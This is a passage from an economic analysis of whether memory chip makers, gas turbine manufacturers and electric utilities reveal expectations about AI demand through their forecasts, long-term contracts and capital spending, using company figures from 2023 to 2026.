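SK Hynix cut its budget the most in 2023 but became the leader in HBM, while Samsung kept spending and fell behind. SK Hynix had announced the first HBM in 2013, after developing it with the chip designer AMD, and started mass-producing HBM3 for Nvidia in June 2022. Samsung had done well with an earlier generation, but Korean newspapers later reported that it had scaled back its HBM work in 2019 because it expected the market to stay small. In October 2024 Samsung apologized for its poor results and disclosed a delay in selling its newest HBM to a major customer.

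If those reports are right, Samsung's retreat did reveal a mistaken belief about demand. SK Hynix is harder to credit with foresight about AI. It started making HBM3 five months before ChatGPT's release, and it halved its capex in the year that demand for accelerators took off. Its advantage came mostly from years of practice at stacking chips and from working closely with Nvidia, so it had a product ready when Nvidia suddenly needed far more of it. SK Hynix deserves some credit for keeping a small product line going when Samsung lost interest, but that required only modest optimism.

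In 2023, the useful information about Samsung's and SK Hynix's bets on AI was in one small part of their budgets, as it was with TSMC's packaging plants. A forecaster who compared only the two companies' total capex would have been misled into concluding that Samsung was betting on AI and SK Hynix wasn't.

A company's share of the HBM market also doesn't show how much demand it expects. Micron keeps its share of HBM close to its share of all DRAM so that it can keep supplying carmakers, phone makers and others. In the spring of 2026, it had little financial reason to do otherwise, because its phone and PC business had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 87%, compared with 83% for the business that sells to the largest cloud companies.

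### Micron's forecasts of the HBM market

Micron has repeatedly raised its forecast of worldwide HBM sales. In September 2024 it expected sales to grow from about $4 billion in 2023 to over $25 billion in 2025. That December it put the 2024 market at $16 billion and forecast four times as much in 2028 (TechRadar's *Micron wants a bigger slice of the $100 billion HBM market*). By mid-2025 it expected $35 billion for 2025 (Creative Strategies' *Micron Q3*). In December 2025 it forecast that the market would reach $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously forecast (AllMind's *Q1 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*). Six months later it expected the market to pass $100 billion easily in 2027 (AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*).

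| Date of forecast | Micron's forecast of worldwide HBM sales | Micron's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Over $25 billion in 2025 | About $35 billion |
| December 2024 | $64 billion in 2028; over $100 billion by 2030 | Over $100 billion in 2027 |
| December 2025 | About $100 billion in 2028 | Over $100 billion in 2027 |

Both December forecasts assumed growth of just over 40% a year. Sales roughly doubled in 2025 and would have to grow by about 69% a year to reach $100 billion in 2027. Like TSMC with its AI revenue, Micron recognized that the market had become bigger than expected but did not raise its forecast growth rate.

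However, Micron measures the market in dollars, and HBM prices for 2027 are sharply higher than for 2026, according to *Micron Earnings Call* (Bao 2026, in Chinese). Micron's December 2025 forecast implied sales of about $70 billion in 2027. If prices are 30% higher than Micron assumed, $100 billion would buy only about 10% more memory than it forecast. Micron also has no independent count of the market to check its figures against, and it gains from making the market look large.

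Micron's forecasts of server sales are useful because they cover such short periods. In September 2025, with only about three months of the year left, Micron raised its forecast of 2025 growth in server shipments from mid-single digits to about 10% (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). In June 2026 it raised its forecast for 2026 from low double digits to the high teens. Micron is unlikely to have a reliable private forecast for 2030 when its forecasts for the current year can be this wrong.

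### Could memory makers have seen it coming in 2024?

Patel says that SemiAnalysis argued in 2024 that AI would soon need far more memory. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. As a model writes, it stores numbers for every token so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

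Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a widely used model from mid-2024, shows how quickly this adds up. The model has 80 layers. In each layer it stores two sets of numbers for every token (the keys and the values), and each set has 8 groups of 128 numbers that take 2 bytes each:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes per token

A text of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 2.7 gigabytes of cache. A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model could handle, needs about 43 gigabytes. That is more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100, the leading accelerator at the time. A server also has to keep a separate cache for most of the users it is serving at once.

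The argument was right about the direction of demand, but a memory maker in 2024 had good reason to hesitate, because engineers were finding ways to shrink the cache. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93% less cache than its previous model, so the same memory could hold about 14 times as much text. To forecast memory demand, a planner would have had to guess how fast such savings would spread, how many people would use the models, and how long their texts would be. Ignoring this kind of technical progress had helped ruin the fiber makers of 2000.

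According to Patel, it took about a year for the argument to show up in memory prices. Memory makers then took another three to six months to start building fabs, and a fab takes about two years to build, so new fabs won't add much supply until late 2027 or 2028.

The way companies sold HBM may explain part of the delay. Franklin Templeton notes that they sold it under longer contracts at prices agreed before the shortage, so its profit margins fell below those of ordinary DRAM. As a result, prices for the memory most closely tied to AI were slow to reflect its scarcity. The clearest signal had to come from ordinary memory, but phone and PC makers were still buying cautiously in 2024. After the losses of 2023, few managers would have wanted to order a fab based on an argument about context lengths. Memory makers could also convert existing lines to HBM for a while, which delayed the need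 for new buildings.

### How contracts held up in 2022 and 2023

Chip buyers also signed many long-term agreements during the shortage of 2021. Micron told investors in 2022 that annual volume agreements covered more than three quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years earlier. The agreements generally did not fix prices, and Micron's revenue still halved in 2023.

Some foundries had stronger contracts. When the American foundry GlobalFoundries went public in 2021, it reported customer commitments of about $20 billion over several years, backed by roughly $2.5 billion in advance payments and reservation fees. When demand weakened in 2023, it let some customers spread their purchases over a longer period and collected payments from others that bought too little. Its revenue fell by 9%. Contracts explain only part of why it fell less than Micron's, because memory prices swing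 more than foundry prices in any slump.

Himax, a Taiwanese designer of display chips, paid in 2023 to end some foundry agreements early. Qorvo, which makes radio chips for phones, took charges for wafers it had promised to buy but no longer needed. Most contracts from this period are private, so outsiders can't work out what share of customers renegotiated, deferred or paid to end their agreements. In the known cases, prepayments and penalties gave suppliers some protection, but promised volumes alone gave them very little.

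### The agreements of 2026

Memory makers now have much longer contracts. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes agreements of three to five years with AI and cloud companies. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July Samsung had signed with five large data center customers and was close to signing with five more. Park (2026, in Korean) compares the three makers and finds that their terms differ considerably.

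| | Micron | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years, some now running to 2031 | Five years, with a year added each year | Five years |
| Extent | 26 agreements; at least $150 billion | 60–70% of capacity planned | 14 customers; over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
| Price | Floor and ceiling in the largest agreements | Floor for standard products | Varies by customer |
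| Money up front | $32 billion, mostly cash deposits | Prepayments, about a quarter received by August | Varies by customer |

Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. Its agreements are take-or-pay, and Sumit Sadana, its chief business officer, said in June that no provision lets a customer leave. Lichtenberg wrote that customers who leave don't get their deposits back. Sadana described a more limited right, under which Micron can deduct missed purchases from the deposit and the customer still owes whatever the deposit doesn't cover. If the customer buys as promised, Micron returns the deposit, mostly in the second half of the term.

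The price floor is probably between 40% and 50% of what Micron charged in the spring of 2026, so market prices could fall by half before it made much difference. Micron says the floor guarantees a gross margin well above its best in earlier booms, which was a little over 60%. But production costs that spring were only about 15% of the price, so at the same cost, even a price 60% lower would give a margin of just over 60%.

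A buyer that signs still takes a risk, because a year earlier the same memory had cost less than 30. If AI demand collapsed and prices returned to that level, the buyer would have to keep paying well above the market price through 2030. Signing is therefore good evidence that the buyer doesn't expect a collapse, but much weaker evidence that it expects the shortage to last, since a buyer worried about running out in 2027 might accept the later risk to secure supply.

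Micron also gave up some freedom to raise prices. The largest agreements cap the price of existing products at the market level of spring 2026, though Micron can charge more for new kinds of memory. It expects about 40% of its revenue to come under such caps or fixed prices once it has signed all the agreements it plans. Sanjay Mehrotra, the chief executive, says he can't see when supply will catch up with demand, but a company fully confident of a long shortage would be reluctant to cap its prices for five years. Micron seems to have accepted the caps in exchange for protection against another slump.

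That insurance covers only part of Micron's business. The $150 billion minimum comes to about $35 billion a year, while Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the next quarter alone. The deposits cover about a fifth of the minimum. If a customer refused to pay the rest, Micron would have to sue one of its largest buyers to collect it. Before these agreements, a post on the Motley Fool's investor forum, *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, argued that "sold out" HBM did not necessarily mean take-or-pay, and that customers would force better terms in a glut. Micron's new contracts are take-or-pay, but nobody will know whether customers can force better terms until there is a glut.

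The evidence would become much weaker if memory makers started lending to their customers. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports industry talk of Samsung and SK Hynix giving AI customers financial support. A deposit that the supplier indirectly funded would be no better evidence than the orders Lucent received from telephone companies it had lent to.

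### Spending plans for 2027

Micron's investment plans have risen about as fast as its forecasts. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*, in September 2025 it planned capex of $18 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in early September 2026. It raised this to about $20 billion in December (MarketBeat, 2025) and to more than $25 billion in March. Analysts had expected $22.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By June the plan was about $27 billion.

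That month an analyst asked whether capex in fiscal 2027 could go well above $50 billion, perhaps to $55 or $60 billion. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, said no, and that Micron would need to update investors if the number were that large. Bao reports that just over three months later, Micron forecast about $25 billion for the first half of the year and more for the second, which puts the total above $50 billion.

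In June, Micron said construction would account for more than half of the increase. Its first new fab in Idaho should produce wafers in mid-2027 and its second in late 2028. A factory it bought in Taiwan should be shipping meaningful amounts by mid-2027. Buildings commit Micron to less than machines do, and the company told investors it would adjust its supply plans to the market. But it has signed a multiyear agreement with ASML for EUV tools, which is stronger evidence that it intends to equip the buildings.

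SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). That is less than 40% of its revenue in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-time gain on its stake in another memory maker. Micron's capex was about 45% of its revenue in 2023, a very bad year, and about 20% in fiscal 2026.

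A company that expects a shortage until 2030 and earns margins of 80% may still not invest much more of its income, partly because it lacks cleanrooms and skilled workers and partly because new capacity lowers the price of everything it already sells. Suppose three makers of equal size share the market, and each 1% of additional memory lowers the price by 3%. If one maker expands by 10%, total supply rises by 3.3% and the price falls by 10%. That maker now sells 10% more memory at a 10% lower price, so its revenue falls by 1%, and it also has to pay for a new fab. It might therefore choose not to build even if it were certain that demand for AI would be strong.

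The new agreements weaken this reason for restraint, because the price of contracted memory can't fall below the floor however much the industry builds. Makers may therefore add capacity even if their beliefs about AI haven't changed. Competition could also lead them to build more. Chinese memory makers are growing, though Sadana said in June that they still sold almost entirely within China.

All three companies now predict a long shortage. Samsung expects it to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last through 2030. The forecasts for 2027 are fairly safe because fabs are slow to build. The later forecasts depend on demand, which these companies have repeatedly misjudged. The companies also made them while negotiating five-year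 contracts with customers who would pay more if they expected a long shortage.

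## Gas turbine makers since 2023

Memory makers have sold much of their output through 2028, but gas turbine makers are selling even further ahead. By July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The company was General Electric's power business until 2024, and it has more gas turbines in service than any other manufacturer. Its main rivals are Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. All three companies remember the early 2000s, when buyers canceled orders after manufacturers had expanded their factories to fill them.

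### The queue at GE Vernova

GE Vernova took orders for roughly 10 gigawatts of turbines in 2023 and about 20 in 2024, and its queue has more than doubled since then. The figures below come from its quarterly reports to investors, including the *GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). The first and last rows are estimates based on signings and deliveries.

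| End of | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) | Signed in the quarter (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 29 | 21 | 50 | |
| June 2025 | 29 | 25 | 55 | 9 |
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 | over 20 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 | 21 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 | 20 |
| September 2026 | | | about 123 | about 11 |

Signings fell by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, to 11 gigawatts, which is still about twice what the factories can make in a quarter. The title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* is therefore a fair description. Prices kept rising. ServerNews' *GE Vernova's order backlog reaches $197 billion* (2026, in Russian) reports that turbine orders cost over 20% more than in the last quarter of 2025, and that GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt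 in 2026 to be nearly 50% above the 2025 average. If buyers had been losing interest, prices would probably have stopped rising. It seems more likely that fewer buyers wanted to commit to a turbine arriving in 2031, or that the first half of the year was unusually busy.

GE Vernova has consistently underestimated its own orders, even over a few months. In October 2025 it expected to have nearly 70 gigawatts under contract by December and ended up with 83. In January its goal was about 100 by the end of 2026, according to MarketBeat, and it reached that in March. In April it forecast 10 to 15 gigawatts of signings for the next quarter and signed 20. It has since raised its year-end forecast to at least 125 and then to at least 130. Micron also underestimated server sales over similarly short periods. Neither company seems to have a good private forecast of AI demand that an outsider could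 infer from its plans.

### What a reservation commits the buyer to

Slot reservations make up more than half of GE Vernova's queue, up from about two fifths in March 2025. The contracts are private, but in general a buyer who gives up a reservation loses the reservation fee, while a buyer who cancels a firm order owes charges that rise as the manufacturer builds the turbine.

GE Vernova's accounts allow a rough estimate of the size of the fees. In the first quarter of 2026, changes in working capital brought in $5.3 billion in cash, mainly from down payments on turbines and grid equipment. The company signed 21 gigawatts of turbine agreements that quarter, which would be worth $21 billion at $1,000 per kilowatt. Even if all the cash had come from new turbine customers, they would have paid only about a quarter of the price up front. The actual share was probably well below that, because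 some of the cash was for grid equipment and some came from older reservations turning into firm orders.

Suppose a turbine costs 100 and a reservation costs 5, which the maker credits toward the price if the buyer goes ahead. The buyer isn't sure its power plant will get permits and financing. If it does, having a turbine on time instead of years late is worth 20. Let p be the probability that the project goes ahead. Reserving a slot is worthwhile if

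20 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

or whenever p is above 20%. If the buyer instead had to place a firm order with a cancellation charge of 40, p would have to be above 67%. A queue made up of reservations can therefore contain many projects that their own developers think will probably fail. Developers can also reserve slots from two makers for one power plant, as computer makers did with memory chips in the 1980s.

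So far, many reservations at GE Vernova have become orders. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that 10 gigawatts of reservations were converted in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 3 gigawatts a year earlier, according to an *Earnings call transcript*. The table implies that about 17 of the 20 gigawatts signed that quarter were new reservations and about 3 were immediate firm orders. Rising prices encourage buyers to convert, because an old reservation may secure a turbine below the current price. That incentive would disappear if prices fell, and many power projects would be in trouble at the same time.

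For an AI company, the deposit on turbines is tiny compared with the cost of the data center they would power. A 10% deposit on a gigawatt of turbines at $1,500 per kilowatt would be $150 million, or about 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion that SemiAnalysis estimates for the finished data center. A hyperscaler might therefore pay the deposit even if it seriously doubted that it would need the data center in 2030.

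### How much of the queue is for AI?

GE Vernova told investors in April 2026 that about 20% of its contracted gigawatts were explicitly for data centers and the other 80% for traditional customers. In October 2025, hyperscalers held about a third of paid reservations, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook*. That would be about 10 gigawatts, or 16% of the total queue at the time. The gigawatts explicitly for data centers therefore seem to have doubled in six months.

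The true share must be higher, because many utilities are buying turbines to serve data centers they expect to connect. GE Vernova doesn't publish enough to measure this, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If 40 to 60% of the traditional customers' gigawatts are for the United States, and one third to two thirds of those are meant for data centers, that adds 11 to 32 gigawatts to the 20 explicitly for data centers, for a total of roughly 30 to 50% of the April queue. The rest has little to do with AI. The company had almost 90 customers in 24 countries, and its new agreements that quarter included some in Vietnam, Mexico and Brazil.

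GE Vernova's electrical equipment sales are more direct evidence of data center construction than its turbine orders. The company sold data centers $600 million of substations, switchgear and similar products in 2024, and about $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. An analyst on the April call recalled the company's estimate that it could sell $200–300 million of this equipment per gigawatt of data center. At that rate, one quarter's orders would equip 8 to 12 gigawatts. The company may now sell more per gigawatt, which would lower the estimate, but it doesn't win every contract, which would raise it. These orders are a better guide to data centers in 2027 than the turbine queue, because buyers need the equipment sooner and have less reason to order it for a project that may never happen.

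### What the makers are building

Turbine makers' factory plans show what the makers expect better than their order books do, since a full order book mainly reflects what buyers expect. In October 2025, GE Vernova was on track to produce 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he did not yet see a justification for expanding further, according to Utility Dive. By April 2026, the company was planning for 24 gigawatts in 2028, MarketBeat reported. Over those six months, its queue had grown by 38 gigawatts, while its planned annual output had risen by 4 gigawatts.

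In September 2026 Strazik said the company was accelerating its capacity additions by 50%, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. It isn't clear whether the 50% applies to the planned increase of 4 gigawatts, which would mean 2 more gigawatts a year, or to total output, which would mean about 10 more. Either way, less than a year after seeing no case for growth beyond 20 gigawatts, GE Vernova had revised its plans twice.

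Most of this expansion has been inside existing factories. By April 2026 GE Vernova had installed over 280 new machines in them, and it expected to have added about 1,800 American production workers across the company by the end of the year. Expanding existing factories is cheaper than building a new one and easier to reverse, so it requires less confidence in demand. It also takes time to raise output. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts of turbines in the second quarter, compared with 5 a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2026). Shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but the company had not yet shown that it could make 20 gigawatts in a year.

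If the company succeeds and reaches 24 gigawatts in 2028, as it planned in April, it will deliver about 100 gigawatts from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. That is less than the 116 gigawatts it had under contract at the start of the period, which explains why new customers had to seek delivery in 2031.

GE Vernova's rivals plan to grow faster. Siemens Energy sold 194 gas turbines in its fiscal year 2025, about twice as many as the year before. In November 2025 it told investors that it would raise annual capacity from roughly 17 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Mitsubishi Heavy had planned to expand by 30%, but in 2025 decided to double its capacity within two years. These plans make it harder to say that turbine makers as a group doubt the boom. The three companies face much the same demand and went through the same bust, yet their planned growth ranges from about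 20% to 100%. A forecaster who looked only at GE Vernova would have thought the industry more cautious than it was.

### Checking the $100 billion estimate

A 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimated that the three largest makers would sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, for around 100 gigawatts, while spending a combined $5 billion a year on capex. (It lists Mitsubishi Electric as the third maker, but Mitsubishi Heavy builds the turbines.) The sales estimate looks far too low. GE Vernova alone can deliver about 100 gigawatts in roughly that time, and Siemens Energy plans a higher annual output than GE Vernova. The three could plausibly sell 250 gigawatts, worth $250 billion at the essay's price of $1,000 per kilowatt.

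The capex estimate is better supported. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova generated $5.5 billion in cash from operations and $5.1 billion in free cash flow, which is what remains after capex, so it spent about $400 million on capex, or $1.6 billion at an annual rate. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy are of similar size and have each been spending between $1 billion and $2 billion a year, so a total of about $5 billion is reasonable for 2026 and perhaps a little high for 2025.

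GE Vernova's capex, including its grid and wind businesses, came to less than 4% of its revenue, compared with about a third at TSMC. Over the first half of 2026, GE Vernova returned $3.9 billion to shareholders, several times what it invested in all its factories. It also paid $5.3 billion for full ownership of Prolec GE, a transformer maker. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at Jefferies, told clients that the purchase showed the company preferred to invest in electrical equipment, while investors were focused on turbines. Transformers are useful for any source of electricity and any kind of demand, so they are a safer investment than turbines for a company unsure how long the AI boom will last.

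The essay also argued that hyperscalers could get turbines sooner by paying much more. GE Vernova's customers have now paid almost 50% more per kilowatt, and the company has raised its planned output, though by much less. Supply did respond to price, but most of the extra money has so far gone to shareholders, acquisitions and cash reserves.

### Factories that last for decades

A turbine factory can run for 25 years or more. Suppose a new one costs 100 and makes a profit of 12 a year at ordinary prices. Discounted at 8%, 25 years of profits are worth about 128 on the day it opens, so it is worth building. If demand collapses after four years, the profits are worth only about 40. A maker who was certain of an AI boom until 2032 but expected a slump afterward would therefore not build, while one with no opinion on AI would build if it expected steady growth in electricity use until the 2050s.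 Because the decision depends mostly on expected demand after 2032, it is weak evidence about AI in the next five years.

Fear of a slump in the 2030s explains the caution of 2024 better than that of 2026, when it was no longer enough to justify expanding only slightly. By then, high prices had shortened the payback period. Suppose a turbine used to sell for 100 and cost 90 to make. If the price rises to 150 and the cost to 99, the profit goes from 10 to 51. The factory in the example would then earn about 60 a year and pay for itself in less than two years. GE Vernova also had signed agreements for several years of output, so it didn't need to guess whether customers would appear.

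Part of the remaining explanation is that faster turbine production may not help customers much. Strazik said in April that turbines often don't hold up a project, because permits, construction and fuel supply take about three years anyway. His customers' choices support this. In January GE Vernova had about 10 gigawatts of slots left for 2029. Over the next three months, many buyers chose 2030 because it suited their construction schedules, even though earlier slots were still available.

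More output would also lower prices on everything GE Vernova sells, as it would for memory makers. But a turbine maker that runs out of production slots can lose a customer for good. ServerNews carried a report in 2026 that Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company that had long been a minor competitor, had overtaken Siemens Energy in American gas turbine orders. Losing a sale also means losing decades of maintenance work on the turbine, which is often more profitable than selling it. GE Vernova's $93 billion backlog of service work in the third quarter was almost as large as its equipment backlog. In the newsvendor model, these potential losses make u much higher for GE Vernova than for TSMC, whose customers mostly wait. GE Vernova's modest plans are therefore somewhat better evidence of doubt about long-run turbine demand than TSMC's were of doubt about AI.

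### Engines, fuel cells and newcomers

Data centers that can't wait for a large turbine can buy smaller machines. The closest substitutes are aircraft-derived turbines, which are based on jet engines. They start quickly and are easy to install in groups, but they use more fuel per unit of electricity than a large modern gas plant. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, along with 52 heavy-duty turbines. Strazik expects buyers to favor heavy-duty turbines in the 2030s because they are cheaper to run. In October 2025 he also played down competition from fuel cells and mobile generators, saying they cost more per megawatt and have higher fuel costs. He thought they could replace diesel generators as backup power, though. Strazik has a commercial interest in this view because he sells turbines, but these alternatives do cost more.

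Makers of these substitutes can expand with much less money at risk. Bloom Energy, an American company whose fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, decided in 2025 to double its capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, for about $100 million. If its fuel cells sell for $3,000 per kilowatt, the extra gigawatt could bring in $3 billion a year. Even at a 10% profit margin, the expansion would pay for itself in four months of full production. Bloom only needed to believe that demand would stay high for a year or two, so its decision is much better evidence about power demand from data centers in 2027 than a new turbine factory would be, but almost no evidence about demand in 2035.

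Caterpillar, which makes large gas and diesel engines, plans to double its engine capacity by 2030. It also sells engines for mines, ships and oil fields, so it can redirect them if data centers stop buying. In December 2025, Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, started selling a 42-megawatt turbine based on its jet engine. Its first customer, the data center developer Crusoe, ordered 1.21 gigawatts of turbines. Boom had never delivered an engine, so the order is stronger evidence of Crusoe's need for power than of Boom's ability to supply it.

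Some of the demand for substitutes exists only because large turbines and grid connections are slow to arrive. If a data center needs a gigawatt in 2027 and can't get a turbine until 2030, it may buy fuel cells now and reserve a turbine for later. The same gigawatt then appears in two companies' order books. Adding up the expansion plans of every power equipment maker would therefore overstate how much electricity AI companies expect to use, even if every order were firm.

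## Utilities and grid operators

Utilities are among the largest buyers of gas turbines, which they order to meet forecast electricity demand. They publish far more detailed forecasts than chipmakers do, often for 20 years ahead. They also lose less money than other suppliers when a forecast is too high, because their customers pay most of the cost.

### How a load forecast is made

A load forecast comes from a utility or from a grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. It usually covers total electricity use over a year and peak demand, the highest use at any moment, which determines how many power plants the region needs. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that utilities typically forecast demand from homes and businesses by multiplying the expected number of customers by the expected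 use of each. They estimate both from data such as past sales, weather and the state of the economy. For factories, they mostly ask the largest customers about their plans.

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states, from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast. PJM (2026) models ordinary demand with economic forecasts from Moody's Analytics and 403 weather scenarios. It adds data centers separately, because past demand is a poor guide to customers that don't exist yet. Local utilities supply those figures, based largely on requests from developers. The AI-related part of the forecast is therefore mostly a scaled-down tally of requests, and it reflects developers' hopes more than the utilities' own views of AI.

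### Who pays for an empty power plant

A regulated utility usually has a local monopoly, and a state commission sets its prices. The prices cover the cost of investments that the commission approves, plus a return for shareholders. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant for data centers, shareholders put up half the money, and the commission allows them a 10% return, or $50 million in the first year. If the data centers never arrive, shareholders can still earn that return, with households and other businesses paying for it.

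A foundry with an idle factory bears the loss itself. A utility's loss on idle capacity (*o* in the newsvendor model) is close to zero and may even be negative, so the utility can gain by building for demand it considers unlikely. Its capital spending therefore mostly shows what it expects its regulator to approve.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) makes a similar argument, but notes that commissions can refuse to make customers pay for an imprudent investment. Some states, including Ohio, have also opened power generation to competition, so plant owners there bear more of the risk, though the power lines remain a monopoly. Still, the incentive to invest is strong. In February 2026, American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in 11 states, forecast that its operating earnings would grow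 by 7 to 9% a year and presented a five-year capital spending plan of $72 billion (AEP, 2026). A company with that growth target has little reason to tell a developer that its request looks unrealistic.

### Forecasts from the 2000s

Utilities were overestimating demand long before the AI boom. Carvallo, Larsen and their coauthors at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared plans that 12 utilities in the western United States made between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand through 2014. Eleven of the 12 had overestimated the growth in electricity use. The average forecast was growth of 1.6% a year, while actual growth averaged almost exactly zero.

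Over the whole period, the forecasts ranged from 2% too low at NorthWestern Energy to 19% too high at Portland General Electric. The 12 forecasts combined were about 7.5% too high. Peak demand was a little easier to forecast, but eight of the 11 utilities that reported a peak forecast still overestimated its growth.

The 2008 recession explains part of this. But utilities kept overestimating in later plans because they expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had from earlier recessions. The journal version of the study, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), also cites overly optimistic economic assumptions as a key reason.

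Utilities with more industrial customers tended to make larger errors, probably because a single factory opening or closing can change demand a lot. Data centers are an extreme case, since one campus can use as much power as a city. Carvallo and colleagues also found that the capacity utilities added didn't closely follow changes in demand. Together, the 12 utilities added about as much as they had planned, even though the growth they had planned for never came. Retirements of old plants explain some of these additions, but the mismatch still makes it harder to infer a utility's view of demand from its spending.

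### From 24 gigawatts to 166

The consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, report that forecast five-year growth in US peak demand rose from 24 gigawatts in 2022 to 38 in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. John Wilson recalled thinking the 2023 figure was "huge," according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. The firm's 2024 edition gave a headline figure of 128 gigawatts (RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*), twice the 64 that the 2025 edition shows for that year's filings. Texas accounted for a third of the 128.

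About 90 of the 166 gigawatts are for data centers. Wilson and colleagues think this part is about 25 gigawatts too high, because market analysts expect growth closer to 65. They also found that the forecasts imply new customers will average 96% of their peak demand, which is a problem because large data centers served by Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, averaged 82% in 2024.

Electricity use grew by 0.9% a year from 2021 to 2024, much slower than the 5.7% a year that the filings imply for 2025 to 2030. Federal statistics in Green Risks' *EIA Forecast Growth in Fossil Fuel Electricity Generation due to Data Centers* (2026) show growth of 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, though 2020 was a low starting point because of the pandemic. The same article reports a government forecast of 1% growth in 2026 and 3% in 2027. If that forecast is right, reaching the level in the filings would require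 growth of about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030, which last happened in the 1950s and 1960s.

PJM has changed its forecast even more. In 2021 it expected peak demand to grow by 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years (Behr 2026, *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*). In January 2026 it forecast 3.6% a year, or 42% over ten years, with a peak of about 222 gigawatts in 2036. Forecasters who extend the recent past will expect too much growth when it is about to slow down, as the utilities of the 2000s did, and too little when it is about to speed up, as PJM did in 2021.

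PJM's 2026 forecast is lower than its previous one through 2032 and higher after that. PJM cut expected peak demand for the summer of 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts, partly because it vetted data centers more strictly, according to Utility Dive. It assumed that data centers would use 70% of their final capacity unless a utility could justify another figure, and it compared the total with national projections (PJM, 2026). The stricter checks lowered the forecast for the years in which developers should already have land and contracts, but there is much less to check for the years after 2032.

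### What the meters show

PJM now publishes comparisons of its large-load forecasts with actual use. The first, the *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), covers July 2025 and doesn't support the view that data center forecasts are always inflated.

| Zone | Forecast for July 2025 (MW) | Actual (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago) | 546 | 623 |
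| Public Service (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 |

Actual use in these four zones was 8% higher than the forecast. But PJM had made the forecast only six months earlier, when nearly all of these data centers must have been running or close to finished, so its accuracy is weak evidence about 2030. Boyd (2026) adds in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include some customers other than data centers.

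Dominion serves the world's largest cluster of data centers and has long experience of forecasting their demand. Its zone accounted for 68% of PJM's large load in July 2025, but PJM expects this share to fall to 36% by 2030. PJM expects data center demand to grow by up to about 30 gigawatts over those five years. These figures imply that more than 70% of the growth will be in other zones, most of which have little or no forecasting record to check.

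The figures for Texas are harder to interpret. S&P Global (2026) estimated in July that data centers on the grid of ERCOT, which serves most of the state, would use 4 gigawatts in 2026 and perhaps 8 by 2030. Two months earlier, another S&P Global outlook put Texas data centers at 13.5 gigawatts in 2026. The small part of Texas outside ERCOT can't explain the gap, so the two estimates must measure different things. ERCOT also discounts what utilities report, because it found that existing data centers used only about half the power they had requested. In April 2025, the utilities' figures implied peak demand of 218 gigawatts in 2031, and ERCOT's adjusted forecast was 145.

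### One data center, several requests

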